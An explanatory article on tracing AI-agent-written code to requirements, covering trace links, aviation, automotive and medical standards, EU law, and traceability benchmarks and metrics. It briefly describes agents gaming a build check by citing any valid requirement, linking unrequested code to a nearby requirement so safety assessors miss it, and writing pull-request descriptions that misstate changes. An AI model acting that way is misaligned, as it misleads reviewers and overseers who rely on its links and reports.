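# Tracing AI-generated code back to the requirements that justify it

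## What a trace link is and why agent-written code often lacks one

Requirements traceability is the software engineering practice of recording which requirements led to each piece of a system. A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do or a condition it must meet. A trace link is a recorded connection between a requirement and a piece of code, a test or another work product. Teams in safety-critical fields such as aviation and medical devices keep these links partly because standards require it, but most other teams have never kept them. Coding agents are AI systems that plan, write and change code over many steps with little human typing. Traceability matters more now that they produce a large share of new software and the person responsible for a program may have typed none of it.

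*An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) gave the definition of traceability that most later work uses, which is the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement" both forwards and backwards, from its origins through specification and development to use and later revision. The IEEE's vocabulary of systems and software engineering lists several senses of the word, including the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". This sense is stricter in one respect. Even if a team can follow every requirement to its code, any other code that no requirement led to fails to meet the IEEE definition.

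### Tracing forwards and backwards

eTour is a tourism application that researchers use as a benchmark for tracing. One of its requirements, UC53, is a use case, meaning a requirement written as a short sequence of steps between a user and the system. A tourist submits feedback about a site. The system checks that this tourist has not already left feedback there, validates the input, stores it, and adds the site to the tourist's list of visited sites. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, use it as their opening example, because the benchmark links this one use case to six Java files.

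Someone who wants to change the rule about repeat feedback can follow the links from UC53 to the six files that implement it. Someone else might open one of those files, CulturalHeritageVisitChecker, and wonder what it is for and whether it is safe to delete. They can follow the same link back to UC53. The file's name doesn't refer to feedback, and the name of another of the six, ControlData, is even less informative, so without the link they would have to work out the answer from the code.

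Teams often record their links in a traceability matrix, a table with requirements down one side, code files or tests along the other, and a mark for each link. UC53 would be one row with six marks. An empty row means nobody has linked any code to that requirement. An empty column can mean either that no requirement justifies the file or that nobody has recorded the link, and the table doesn't show which. Most cells in any real matrix are blank. Banerjee and colleagues put the number of possible requirement-and-file pairs in existing benchmarks at roughly 6,700 to 29,600, and true links often make up only 1% to 5% of them.

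Tracing forwards helps a team notice that something is missing. *TraceDev* (2026) gives an example, again from eTour. ChatDev, a system of language-model agents that divide up the work of a software team, wrote code for a use case with the entry condition "The agency has logged in". The code followed the main steps of the use case but left out the login condition. *TraceDev* attributes this to the absence of traceability during generation, but one program is weak evidence for that, especially from a model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that is now well behind the best. A link from the whole use case to the generated file would have hidden the omission, because the matrix would have shown the use case as covered. The gap only becomes visible if the login condition has its own link.

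Tracing backwards finds the opposite fault, which is code that no requirement justifies. *Bidirectional Requirements Traceability* says the purpose of backward tracing is to stop people from expanding the project with design elements, code or tests that the requirements do not call for, known as gold plating. If an agent is told to build the feedback form and also adds a system for ranking tourists by how much they write, the ranking code has no requirement. Somebody then has to decide whether the ranking is a good idea, and either write a requirement for it or remove the code.

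### Origin, relation and justification

Projects keep other records about code that are easily confused with trace links. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) separates provenance, which concerns where something came from, from traceability, which concerns how things relate. Justifiability goes further than both and concerns whether there was good reason to accept something.

If an agent wrote the check that stops a tourist from leaving feedback twice, a provenance record might show which model produced those lines, when, and which developer had started the session. A trace link would connect the lines to UC53. To show that accepting them was reasonable, the project would need more evidence, such as a test in which a second submission fails and the name of a reviewer who saw the result before the code was merged. Any of these can exist without the others. Provenance can be complete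 for code that nobody asked for, and a link can correctly identify the lines as an attempt at UC53 even if the check compares the wrong field and lets every duplicate through.

The standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which covers the software life cycle, defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship among things such as requirements, system elements, verifications and tasks. *From Traceability to Justifiability* interprets such definitions as already pointing toward justification, and the IEEE phrase about a reason for existing suggests the same. In practice, organizations approximate traceability with ticket keys, build numbers and consistent identifiers. A ticket number on a commit (a saved set of changes in a project's version history) leads the reader to the ticket, but whether the ticket contains a reason depends on whoever wrote it.

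Provenance is useful in its own right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognize machine-generated code unaided. When the researchers told them that code was generated, they searched and verified more, and they repaired it better. The same work distinguishes provenance from answerability and notes that a single pull request (a proposed set of changes that a developer or agent submits for review) may contain human scaffolding, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs. Labeling the whole pull request "AI-generated" would be wrong for part of it, and would not show a reviewer which requirement any part serves.

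### How a link comes to exist

A team can work out a trace link after the code is written, record it during the writing, or have the author declare it.

Working out a trace link afterwards is called trace link recovery. In *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability*, Guo, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024) define it as finding the relations within an existing set of work products. They explain that projects often fail to create links systematically at the start, or lose them, and then need them for a certification or to judge what a change will affect. Software usually proposes the links, and it makes mistakes. On UC53, tools that first narrow down the files by similarity, a common design, find only the two of the six files whose vocabulary is close to the use case.

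Recording a trace link requires software around the agent that saves, during the session, which requirement was in the agent's context and which files the agent then changed.

The code's author declares a link by writing a requirement identifier, a fixed label such as SWR-101, into the code or the commit. *ReqToCode* (2026) makes this compulsory. It represents requirements as code elements called Traceables, and code that does not reference a valid one fails to build, whether a person or a model wrote it. The build can confirm only that the referenced requirement exists, not that the code meets it, so an agent whose task is to get the build to pass can do so by referencing any valid Traceable.

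A link's origin matters when someone disputes it. A recovered link is inferred from the current code. A recorded link is evidence of what happened in the session, though an agent may be given a requirement and still do something unrelated. A declared link is supported only by its author's word and any checks made since.

### What changes when an agent is the author

Trace links were often missing before coding agents existed. Guo and colleagues report that even in regulated fields people often create links ad hoc, as an afterthought for certification, and the resulting sets are incomplete, incorrect, redundant or contradictory. Outside those fields traceability has been rare. *ReqToCode* observes that AI-generated code typically has no link to any requirement unless the developer makes one, and Banerjee and colleagues say much the same. This is unsurprising, because an agent's output is a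 set of changed files, and a program runs just as well without a requirement identifier in it.

The amount of code has grown. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), an Infobae article, reports figures from the stock-market prospectus of the AI company Anthropic. The company's model, Claude, wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. In the three months to the end of September, average daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, a modification or a whole set of changes. Even so, Claude's share has clearly risen. In February 2025 it was in the low single digits of the code merged at the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

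Anthropic makes coding agents, so it is not a typical employer of programmers. Figures from the code-hosting platform GitHub are broader. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports from GitHub's annual figures that more than 40% of the platform's pull requests in September 2026, about 110 million, began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. These figures don't measure how much of the agent's text survived review.

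Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent ten minutes a day noting by hand which requirement each change served. If that work grew 45-fold along with the code, it would take about seven and a half hours a day, which nobody would do. Either software produces most of the links, or the team settles for far fewer and coarser ones, or there are none.

Agents also change what people can do when a link is missing. Gotel and Finkelstein found that people who needed to know where a requirement came from relied on personal contact, because something in the documents was always out of date, undocumented, inaccessible or unusable. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) points out that when the developer is an AI agent, nobody can ask it afterwards to explain its decisions. The same model may give a fluent answer a month later, but unless someone saved the session, it has only the code and documents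 to go on, and its answer is a guess at the reason. Even what agents write at the time can be inaccurate. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which the descriptions on agents' pull requests did not always match the changes.

### Prompts and requirements

Agents have also changed what a link can point to. A link needs a requirement at one end, but the agent may have received a prompt, an instruction typed into a chat window. A developer might type "let tourists rate a site, reuse the ControlData class, keep the code simple." The first part is a requirement, the second is a design decision, and the third is a style preference. *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions* (2026) is named for this kind of mixture, and notes that prompts are often ad hoc and lack the structure of formal requirements.

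The word "requirement" has become ambiguous. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes a practice called prompt programming, in which "requirements" are any instructions that constrain a model's output, such as an instruction to correct the grammar in an e-mail. An instruction that defines how the generated code must behave is also a requirement in the conventional sense. A vendor who advertises links from code to "requirements" could mean either sense.

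Some sentences in a prompt meet the definition of a requirement given above, but they usually lack an identifier, a settled version and any sign that someone with authority agreed to them. The rule that matters may appear only in the sixth message ("no, one rating per visit"), after the agent has built something else. So a link from code to a prompt is good evidence of where the code came from but weak evidence that the code ought to exist. Guo and colleagues note that many projects have replaced traditional requirements with user stories (short descriptions of what a user wants) or issues in a tracker. An issue that the product's owner has read and accepted can justify code without a long specification document.

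Gotel and Finkelstein divided tracing into the part of a requirement's life before it enters the specification and the part after. They studied both over a year with more than 100 practitioners, through focus groups, questionnaires, interviews and observation. Most of the problems that people blamed on poor traceability came from the earlier part, where nobody had recorded how the requirement arose. They thought that formal methods could eliminate the later problems by automatically transforming a specification into a program and replaying the same transformations after every change. Coding agents also turn specifications into programs automatically, but they don't replay the same transformations. Two runs on the same specification will generally produce different code, and neither produces a derivation that ties each part of the program to a sentence in the specification. Chat can also mix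 the two parts of a requirement's life, since the developer may work out what is wanted and ask the agent to build it in the same message.

In spec-driven development, one response to this problem, the team writes the requirements first and gives the document to the agent as input. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* describes this as a way to anchor agents on documented requirements. The document gives a trace link a stable target, but a person or a tool still has to create the link. If an agent also drafted the specification, the link only connects one piece of generated text to another, unless a person has read the requirement and agreed to it.

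## Deciding what the links must show

A team with written requirements and a coding agent has to choose how finely to link the requirements to the code. It could link each requirement to a whole file, a function or a few lines, and it could also link requirements to tests, design documents and hazards. For some products, a regulator has already made part of this choice. Other teams have to decide based on how they plan to use the links.

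### Aircraft software

DO-178C is the main guidance for developing software that flies on civil aircraft. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 20-115D* (2017), applicants should satisfy all the DO-178C objectives for their software's level and produce the data that demonstrates it. The European regulator, EASA, has harmonized its version, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, with the American one as far as practicable.

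The levels run from A, where a software failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. At Level D, the software's high-level requirements must trace to the system requirements, and the finished program must comply with those high-level requirements. Objectives for source code begin at Level C, as do low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. From Level C up, source code must be traceable to the low-level requirements. The team keeps this trace data in both directions so that reviewers can confirm that every low-level requirement has code and that no code performs an undocumented function.

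An applicant could have an agent write Level D software, keep no links to the code, and still comply. At Level C, even a correct link from a file to a broad requirement about regulating cabin pressure would be too coarse.

DO-178C separates the question of whether code traces to a requirement from whether it implements that requirement correctly. An FAA report that reconstructs the reasoning implicit in DO-178C lists the objectives that Level B applicants must meet "with independence", which means that someone other than the developer does the verification. The list includes the compliance of source code with low-level requirements but not its traceability, so the developer may verify the links. The report found that DO-178C seldom explains why its objectives are sufficient, and it gives no reason for this difference. One plausible reason is that the compliance check would expose a false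 link anyway, because the reviewer would be comparing code with an unrelated requirement. The check is less likely to expose a missing link, since the reviewer has no pair to compare.

Code sometimes needs behavior that no higher-level requirement covers, such as reading a sensor at a set rate. In DO-178C, a requirement for such behavior is called "derived", and developers must pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. If an agent adds an unrequested retry loop, the safety assessors may need to see that decision. But if the agent links the loop to the nearest existing requirement, the traceability matrix will look complete and the assessors won't know about the loop.

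### When a tool itself needs qualification

Tool qualification means showing that a tool is dependable enough to do work people would otherwise do. DO-178C requires it when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies the tool's output in the usual way. According to the FAA report, qualification aims to provide at least as much confidence as the process the tool replaced.

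How demanding the qualification is depends on the software's level and on the harm that the tool could do:

- A coding agent produces part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error. At Level D, this requires tool qualification level 4 on a scale where 1 is the most demanding. At Level A it requires level 1.
- A program that checks a set of links for gaps cannot insert an error into the software, but it could fail to detect one. This requires only level 5.
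- If the team also uses the checker's result to justify dropping some other verification or development process, a separate criterion applies. It raises the requirement to level 4 for Level A and B software and leaves it at level 5 below that.

Suppose a program proposes 400 links. If an engineer checks every one and also looks for links the program missed, the program needs no qualification, because the engineer is still doing the required work. If the engineer checks only 40 and accepts the other 360, the program has replaced part of a required review and must be qualified. Most of the potential labor savings therefore require a qualified tool.

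Even level 5 would be awkward for a language model. The applicant must define what the tool has to do in sufficient detail, verify that the installed tool does it, identify the tool's version unambiguously, and ensure that the team uses only authorized releases. But a vendor can change a hosted model without the customer's involvement, and "proposes the right links" is hard to turn into a testable requirement. A simple script that confirms that each low-level requirement's identifier appears somewhere in the code would be much easier to qualify. Aviation teams will probably let models propose links, have people verify them, and qualify only the simple checkers.

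ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, handles tools in a similar way. The team assesses whether a tool malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or leave one undetected, and how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch it. If that likelihood is high, the tool needs no qualification.

### Cars, medical devices and spacecraft

*ReqToCode* describes DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 62304 (the standard for medical device software) as all mandating that every requirement be traceable to its implementation and verification. This is a reasonable summary of what assessors tend to expect, but the standards' clauses differ in how close to the code they require tracing to go.

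Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires each safety requirement to be traceable to its source at the level above, to the requirements derived from it or the design that implements it, and to its verification. This rule covers only safety requirements, so it would not apply to the color of a dashboard icon that has no safety function. It also does not specify how finely a team must link source code.

IEC 62304 requires the development plan to address traceability between system requirements, software requirements, software system tests, and risk controls implemented in software. The list does not include source code, so the standard is less demanding here than its reputation suggests. Where software could contribute to a hazard, the manufacturer must also trace from the hazardous situation to the software item involved, then to the cause, the risk control and the verification of that control. A software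 item can be any identifiable part of the program, so this trace may get no more specific than a large component.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) is more explicit. It recommends a source code traceability analysis to verify that the code implements every element of the design specification, and that each module and function traces back to an element of that specification and to the risk analysis. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that followed only the planning clause of IEC 62304 could reach FDA review without links that the agency recommends.

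NASA makes the project manager responsible for two-way traceability, and the required links depend on the software class. Projects in Classes A to C must link software requirements to design components and design components to code. Class D projects can omit both links but must still link software requirements to system hazards.

Under the FDA's guidance and NASA's rules, teams trace a function to part of the design, and from there to the requirement that justifies it. Coding agents often go straight from a requirement to code without writing a design document. A team can ask the agent for one, but a document written after the code will describe whatever the agent built. Links through it would be almost guaranteed to be complete, but they would be weak evidence that anyone intended the code. It would be better to settle the design before the agent writes the code, or to agree with the assessor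 on direct links from requirements to code.

### What European law requires

Three recent European laws come up often in discussions of software records. None of them requires links from requirements to code.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products sold in the EU that have a data connection. Manufacturers must prepare technical documentation that includes details of the product's design, development and architecture, a cybersecurity risk assessment, the solutions used to meet the Act's essential requirements, and test reports. They must keep it for at least ten years. Most obligations apply from December 11, 2027, but the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents has applied since September 11, 2026. A table linking each essential requirement to the components and tests that address it would be a sensible way to organize this material,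 though the Act does not require one.

The AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, including how the provider developed the system, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the architecture, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. These duties depend on what the product is, so a payroll program does not become a high-risk AI system just because an agent wrote its code. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the date these duties begin for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists, and to August 2028 for AI within products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The current consolidated text gives the date for a particular product.

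The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software as a product. It does not require companies to create any particular record, but it makes having none riskier. If an injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can rebut this. According to a recital, disclosure can include documents the company has to compile from evidence it already has.

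Trace links would count as evidence in a lawsuit, and they can hurt a defendant as well as help. Suppose a company's traceability matrix links the requirement "stop the pump if pressure exceeds the limit" to a function that only displays the pressure. The claimant's lawyer can use the matrix to show that the company believed the safeguard was in place but did not look closely.

### How well real projects have conformed

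*Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) summarizes a 2013 study by Mäder and colleagues of the traceability information that manufacturers submitted to the FDA when seeking approval for medical devices. The manufacturers were all trying to satisfy the FDA's premarket guidance of the time, which the agency replaced in 2023. Almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies, including missing paths, missing and redundant links, and links at an unsuitable level of detail. These problems made it very hard to understand the reasons for individual links. Rempel doesn't say how many submissions there were, so it is hard to judge how far "almost all" generalizes.

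A second study, *Traceability gap analysis for assessing the conformance of software traceability* (Rempel, Mäder and colleagues, 2015; earlier version published in 2014), compared projects with their guidelines more systematically. From each guideline, the researchers extracted a model of the work products it covers and the traces it prescribes between them. They then compared the model with the links that each project had. None of the seven safety-critical systems they examined fully conformed.

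Full conformance is a strict test. A project with a few gaps would fail it, and so would one with hardly any links. But the method mainly checks whether the prescribed links exist, so a link of the right type between the wrong requirement and the wrong file would probably pass. These projects may therefore have been in a worse state than the result suggests.

Both studies predate coding agents, and cost is the usual explanation for such gaps. *ReqToCode* cites a study of 55 practitioners in which 80% named cost as the main barrier to adopting traceability. An agent can fill in a matrix cheaply, so future submissions will probably have far fewer empty cells. It is much less clear that they will have fewer false links, because checking links still costs money.

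### Whether links help engineers

The best-known evidence that links are useful is a controlled experiment in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015). The 71 participants worked on maintenance tasks from two existing programs, the scheduling tool GanttProject and the healthcare application iTrust, and had trace links for half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper, which kept differences in programming skill from dominating the results. On average, participants worked 24% faster with links and produced 50% more correct solutions.

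If "24% faster" means 24% less time, an hour's task would take about 46 minutes. The correctness figure is a ratio, so it could describe a rise from two correct solutions in ten to three, or from four to six. Either rise would be a large benefit from a list of relevant files, which takes little effort to use.

The main limit is that the researchers supplied the links as correct, so the experiment measured how much good links help someone who already has them. It did not measure the effort of making links or the effect of false ones. A participant who followed a false link to the wrong class might have done worse than one who searched without links. The sketches also leave out the compiling and testing that would expose some mistakes in ordinary work. Mäder and Egyed's *Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability* describes an earlier experiment with 52 participants.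 That experiment also used maintenance tasks on two third-party projects, so it supports the later result, but it is not an independent replication because the same pair ran both.

All the participants were people. Links may matter less for speed when an agent does the maintenance, since it can search a whole code base in the time a person needs to open a few files. They could still matter for correctness if the requirement can't be guessed from the code's vocabulary, as with the ControlData file in eTour.

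Rempel and Mäder (2017), in *Preventing Defects*, examined whether traceability affects defects in real projects. According to Mäder's summary in Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues' *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), they studied 24 medium to large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how far the existing links were sufficient to support a given development activity, and related this measure to the component's number of defects. Traceability had a statistically significant effect on the defect rate. The summary does not give the size of the effect, which a team would need to weigh it against the cost of traceability.

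Mäder's wording is causal, but the study was observational. Some of the association probably arises because developers who link their work carefully may also test it carefully, while a rushed component may end up with both missing links and more defects. The experiment makes a causal effect more believable, because links improved correctness when the researchers controlled who had them. But that is no reason to expect that generating a full set of links for finished code will reduce its defects. If careful work produced both the links and the low defect rate, adding links afterwards would do little.

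The wider literature is less encouraging. *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 63 studies from 2000 to 2020, covering 11 maintenance activities, of which change management was the most common. It concluded that the field still needs strong evidence from industry, and that creating and maintaining links is the main cost. So after twenty years of research, the case for links in ordinary commercial software rested largely on plausible arguments and a small number of good studies.

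### Choosing by purpose

Rempel recommends planning links by starting from how they will be used. The team asks the people involved what they want to achieve, identifies the activities that need traceability, and works out which types of link those activities depend on. A link type that serves no activity takes work but brings no benefit. For eTour's feedback feature, links from the use case to whole files would be enough to estimate the effect of changes, but not to check a single condition such as the rule against repeat feedback.

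The purpose also determines which mistakes the team can tolerate. A false link connects a requirement to code that does not implement it, and a missing link is a true connection that nobody recorded. Rempel asked 13 traceability experts to rate how important various problems were, from 1 (minor) to 5 (major). False links and missing links both averaged 3.69. Superfluous links, which the project's plan did not call for, averaged 3.15. The experts were rating the problems in general, but for a particular use, either false links or missing links will matter more.

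Someone estimating the effect of a change wants links to every affected file and can discard a few irrelevant ones. False links do more harm when someone is looking for unrequested code, because one is enough to make that code look justified. Setting a tool to propose more links would therefore improve change estimates but make unrequested code harder to find. A team that uses links for both tasks could keep the tool's unconfirmed proposals for change estimates and use only confirmed links for everything else.

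Missing links can do more harm when there are many files. If they make 300 legitimate files look unrequested, reviewers will stop investigating such files and miss the one that really was unrequested.

Links alone are not enough to establish responsibility in any setting. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists what accountability requires when AI agents act in such systems, including tamper-evident logs, traceable tool use, ways for humans to override the agent, and clear boundaries of responsibility. A trace link can lead to the requirement and so to the person who approved it, but it does not identify who accepted the code.

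| Purpose | More harmful error | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimating the effect of a change | Missing link | The engineer never opens an affected file. A false link costs a few minutes of reading. |
| Checking that every requirement has code | False link | An unimplemented requirement looks finished. A missing link prompts someone to investigate. |
| Finding unrequested code | False link | The code appears to have a justification, so nobody questions it. A missing link causes a false alarm. |
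| Assigning responsibility | False link | The inquiry goes to whoever approved the wrong requirement. A missing link leaves the question visibly open. |

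## Measuring whether links are correct and complete

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often a tool's links are wrong. Each benchmark contains requirements, the code that implements them, and reference links, which are human-made links treated as correct. Researchers run the tool on the requirements and code, then compare the links it proposes with the reference links. A proposed link that matches a reference link is a true positive (TP), and one that doesn't is a false positive (FP). A reference link that the tool failed to propose is a false negative (FN).

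### Precision, recall, F2 and validation cost

Precision (P) is the share of proposed links that are in the reference set, and recall (R) is the share of reference links that the tool proposed:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

F2 combines the two in a single score that gives recall more weight:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

Validation cost is the number of links a tool proposes divided by the number of possible requirement-and-file pairs. It estimates how much reading is left for a person who checks only those links.

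Banerjee and colleagues ran a retrieval tool on eTour. For each use case, it kept the 20 most similar code files and asked GPT-5, a model from 2025, whether each one was linked. It proposed 314 links, of which 169 were correct and 145 false, and it missed 139 of the 308 reference links. The four measures are:

- Precision: 169 / 314 = 53.8%
- Recall: 169 / 308 = 54.9%
- F2: (5 × 0.538 × 0.549) / (4 × 0.538 + 0.549) = 54.7%
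- Validation cost: 314 / 6,728 = 4.7%

Nearly half of the proposed links were wrong, and the tool missed nearly half of the true links. If each pair took two minutes to check, the proposals would take about ten and a half hours and all 6,728 pairs would take 224 hours. These estimates are rough because validation cost treats every pair as equal work, even though one iTrust class has 765 lines and some of eTour's interfaces have about 15.

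Researchers usually favor recall because rejecting a false link takes less work than finding a missing one. In this example, about half of the 314 proposed pairs are true links. To find the 139 missed links, someone would have to search the other 6,414 pairs, of which only one in 46 is a true link. Banerjee and colleagues add that missed links may reduce analysts' trust in the tool.

F2 can be rewritten as 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP), so a missed link counts four times as much as a false one. This factor of four is a convention, not an estimate of how much harm each mistake does to a particular team. Similar F2 scores can also hide large differences in workload. Another configuration in the same study had an F2 of 56.7% on eTour, only two points higher, but it proposed 1,141 links, more than three times as many for a reviewer to read.

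The case for favoring recall also assumes that a person checks every proposed link. *LiSSA* (Fuchß, Hey and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the retrieval tool, reports F2 for that situation. For full automation it uses F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight. A team that puts unchecked links into its traceability matrix should look at precision first, especially if it wants to use the matrix to find unrequested code.

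### Why accuracy misleads

Few pairs are true links. A tool that picked pairs at random would have an expected precision equal to the share of pairs that are true links, however many it picked. The table gives this share for eTour, iTrust, two versions of Dronology (a system for flying drones), and SMOS (an education system whose requirements are in Italian).

| Benchmark | Requirements | Code files | Possible pairs | Reference links | Precision of random guessing | Accuracy of proposing nothing |
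| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eTour | 58 | 116 | 6,728 | 308 | 4.6% | 95.4% |
| iTrust | 131 | 226 | 29,606 | 286 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Dronology, smaller version | 57 | 184 | 10,488 | 393 | 3.7% | 96.3% |
| Dronology, larger version | 99 | 423 | 41,877 | 602 | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| SMOS | 67 | 100 | 6,700 | 1,044 | 15.6% | 84.4% |

Accuracy is the share of all pairs that a tool classifies correctly, including the pairs it correctly leaves unlinked. A program that never proposes a link is 99.0% accurate on iTrust, so a tool advertised as 98% accurate may be useless. The GPT-5 retrieval tool found 137 true links there but also proposed 304 false ones, which gives it a lower accuracy of 98.5%. A tool is more accurate than a program that proposes nothing only if more than half of its proposals are correct.

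Scores are also hard to compare across benchmarks because correct links are much rarer in some than in others. A precision of 30% would be about twice what random guessing gives on SMOS, but about 31 times what it gives on iTrust. F2 is affected too, since a program that linked every requirement to every file would score 19.3% on eTour but only 4.7% on iTrust. Papers still often average F2 over several benchmarks.

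### What the benchmarks contain

The systems are small and old. In *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, Hey and Frattini (2026) report about 12,400 lines of code for eTour and 14,600 for iTrust. Mäder and Egyed used iTrust, a healthcare application, in an experiment published in 2015. Banerjee and colleagues tested only Java code, which they say limits how far their results generalize.

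eTour began as an Italian project, and someone later translated it into English, incompletely and sometimes wrongly. One comment in the code has its meaning reversed, so that a method seems to return nothing when it finds a match. In UC53, the feedback use case, one step tells the user to "confirm the cheide", which is probably a leftover from the Italian *chiede* ("asks"). A tool that compares words can mostly ignore such errors, but a language model that tries to work out what the code does may believe the comment. eTour may therefore underrate language models relative to how they would do on well-documented code.

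Other features of eTour make its links easier to recover than those in many real projects. Banerjee and colleagues found that 37 of 57 use cases share implementation vocabulary with the names in their linked code. Textbooks on requirements discourage such detail, but Hey and Frattini found that it helps tools recover links. They labeled 28 kinds of supposed quality defect in the 189 use cases of eTour and iTrust and tested how each affected five tools. Some defects, such as sentences with no noun phrase at the start, worsened the tools' results. A team that keeps implementation detail out of its requirements might get worse results than eTour would suggest.

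What counts as one requirement also varies. eTour links whole use cases to files, while iTrust links individual subflows, some only a sentence or two long. Only 105 of iTrust's 131 subflows have any reference links. For the other 26, any proposed link counts as false, whether the code doesn't implement the subflow or nobody recorded the link. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Normalized Use-Case Specifications on Traceability* (2026) keeps only requirements that have reference links and uses a language model to rewrite them, splitting some into as many as six, so its iTrust scores are not comparable with scores on the full set.

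Datasets with the same name can differ between papers. *UserTrace* (2025) describes eTour's code identifiers as Italian, but the files that Banerjee and colleagues discuss have English names such as CulturalHeritageVisitChecker. For Dronology, the difference affects published conclusions. Fuchß and colleagues used the larger version in the table, which includes Python code. They did not release it with their other data, so Banerjee and colleagues used a smaller public version. Yet the scores they list for the original tool (22.6% precision and 34.4% recall) are identical to those Fuchß and colleagues published for the larger version. Banerjee and colleagues then attribute a 23.5-point gain in precision to the switch to GPT-5. At least some of that gain could come from the change of dataset, since random guessing is about 2.6 times as precise on the smaller version.

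The smaller Dronology also has four unusually broad requirements among its 57. One of them, RE77, requires each waypoint to have a longitude, latitude and altitude. Its 76 reference links go to 41% of the code files and make up 19% of all the links in the benchmark. One cautious configuration found only two of the 76. Its recall on the whole benchmark was 25.7%, and without RE77 it would have been 31.2%. A tool could handle almost every other requirement well and still score badly, or improve its score a lot by getting better at these four. Averaging the scores of individual requirements would reduce the problem, but most papers pool all the links.

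### How good the reference links are

All these measures treat the reference links as the truth, but people made those links, and Fuchß and colleagues acknowledge that they may be imperfect. Guo and colleagues describe one tracing study that gives no details of how its reference links were created and doesn't make its data public, so nobody else can check the links.

The reference set for UC53 may be imperfect. Its six linked files include two interfaces, IDBVisitBC and IDBVisitPR, and the class DBVisitPR, which stores the tourist's vote and comment. The set leaves out DBVisitBC, which, judging by its name, should implement the first interface, so a tool that proposed DBVisitBC lost precision. The set also includes SiteTableModel, which contains no reference to feedback, visits, ratings or comments. That file may display the list of visited sites, or the link may be a mistake. Missing true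 links make a tool's precision look worse than it is, and false links do the same to its recall.

Thirolf's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Analysis of Project-Intrinsic Context for Automated Traceability Between Documentation and Code*, examined reference links for a related task, tracing sentences in architecture documentation to code. Such documentation describes a system's main components. The existing reference sets for four open-source projects generally linked a sentence that named a component to all of that component's files. In TeaStore, a demonstration web shop, a sentence about saving values in cookies was linked to 77 files, although the logic is in one of them. Sentences that described a component without repeating its name often had no links.

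Thirolf went through the sets by hand and linked each sentence to the code that its author seemed to have in mind, including configuration files and web pages that the old sets had left out. On average across the projects, Thirolf removed at least one old link from 31% of sentences and added at least one new link to 48%. (The thesis's conclusion describes these figures as shares of links, but its table counts sentences.) For JabRef, a reference manager, the number of links fell from 8,268 to 3,851, so a tool that reproduced the old links perfectly would have a precision of at most 47% against the new ones.

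The weighted average F1 of TransArC, a leading tool for this task, fell from 0.882 on the old sets to 0.382 on the new ones. Some of this drop came from the added file types, which TransArC mostly ignores, but even on Java and shell files alone it scored only 0.526. Thirolf's own method, which uses a language model to explore the project's folders, rose from 0.494 to 0.554. It overtook TransArC on the full new sets, but TransArC stayed ahead on Java and shell files.

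The new sets may not be correct either. One person made all the judgments, nobody measured whether a second person would agree, and the person who made them also designed the method that scored best. But the old sets are uncertain too, since switching between two defensible definitions of a link cut a leading tool's score by more than half.

The old reference sets also made some tools appear to fail when the task was impossible. Fuchß and colleagues found that retrieval recovered only 2.7% of JabRef's links when it kept 40 files per sentence. The reference set they used averaged 634 links per sentence, so no tool limited to 40 files per sentence could have recovered more than about 6% of the links.

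Thirolf did not rebuild eTour, iTrust or Dronology, and scores on them might change much less. Still, a lead of two or three points on these benchmarks is weak evidence that one tool is better than another, because a modest number of disputed reference links could reverse it. A precision of 54% means that 46% of the proposed links were outside one particular reference set, but an engineer might accept some of them.

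### Whether the models have already seen the benchmarks

A language model may have been trained on a benchmark's code, or even its reference links. Its score would then overstate how well it would do on a company's private code. Fuchß and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, because they don't know what OpenAI trained its models on. Banerjee and colleagues do not mention the problem among the threats to their study's validity.

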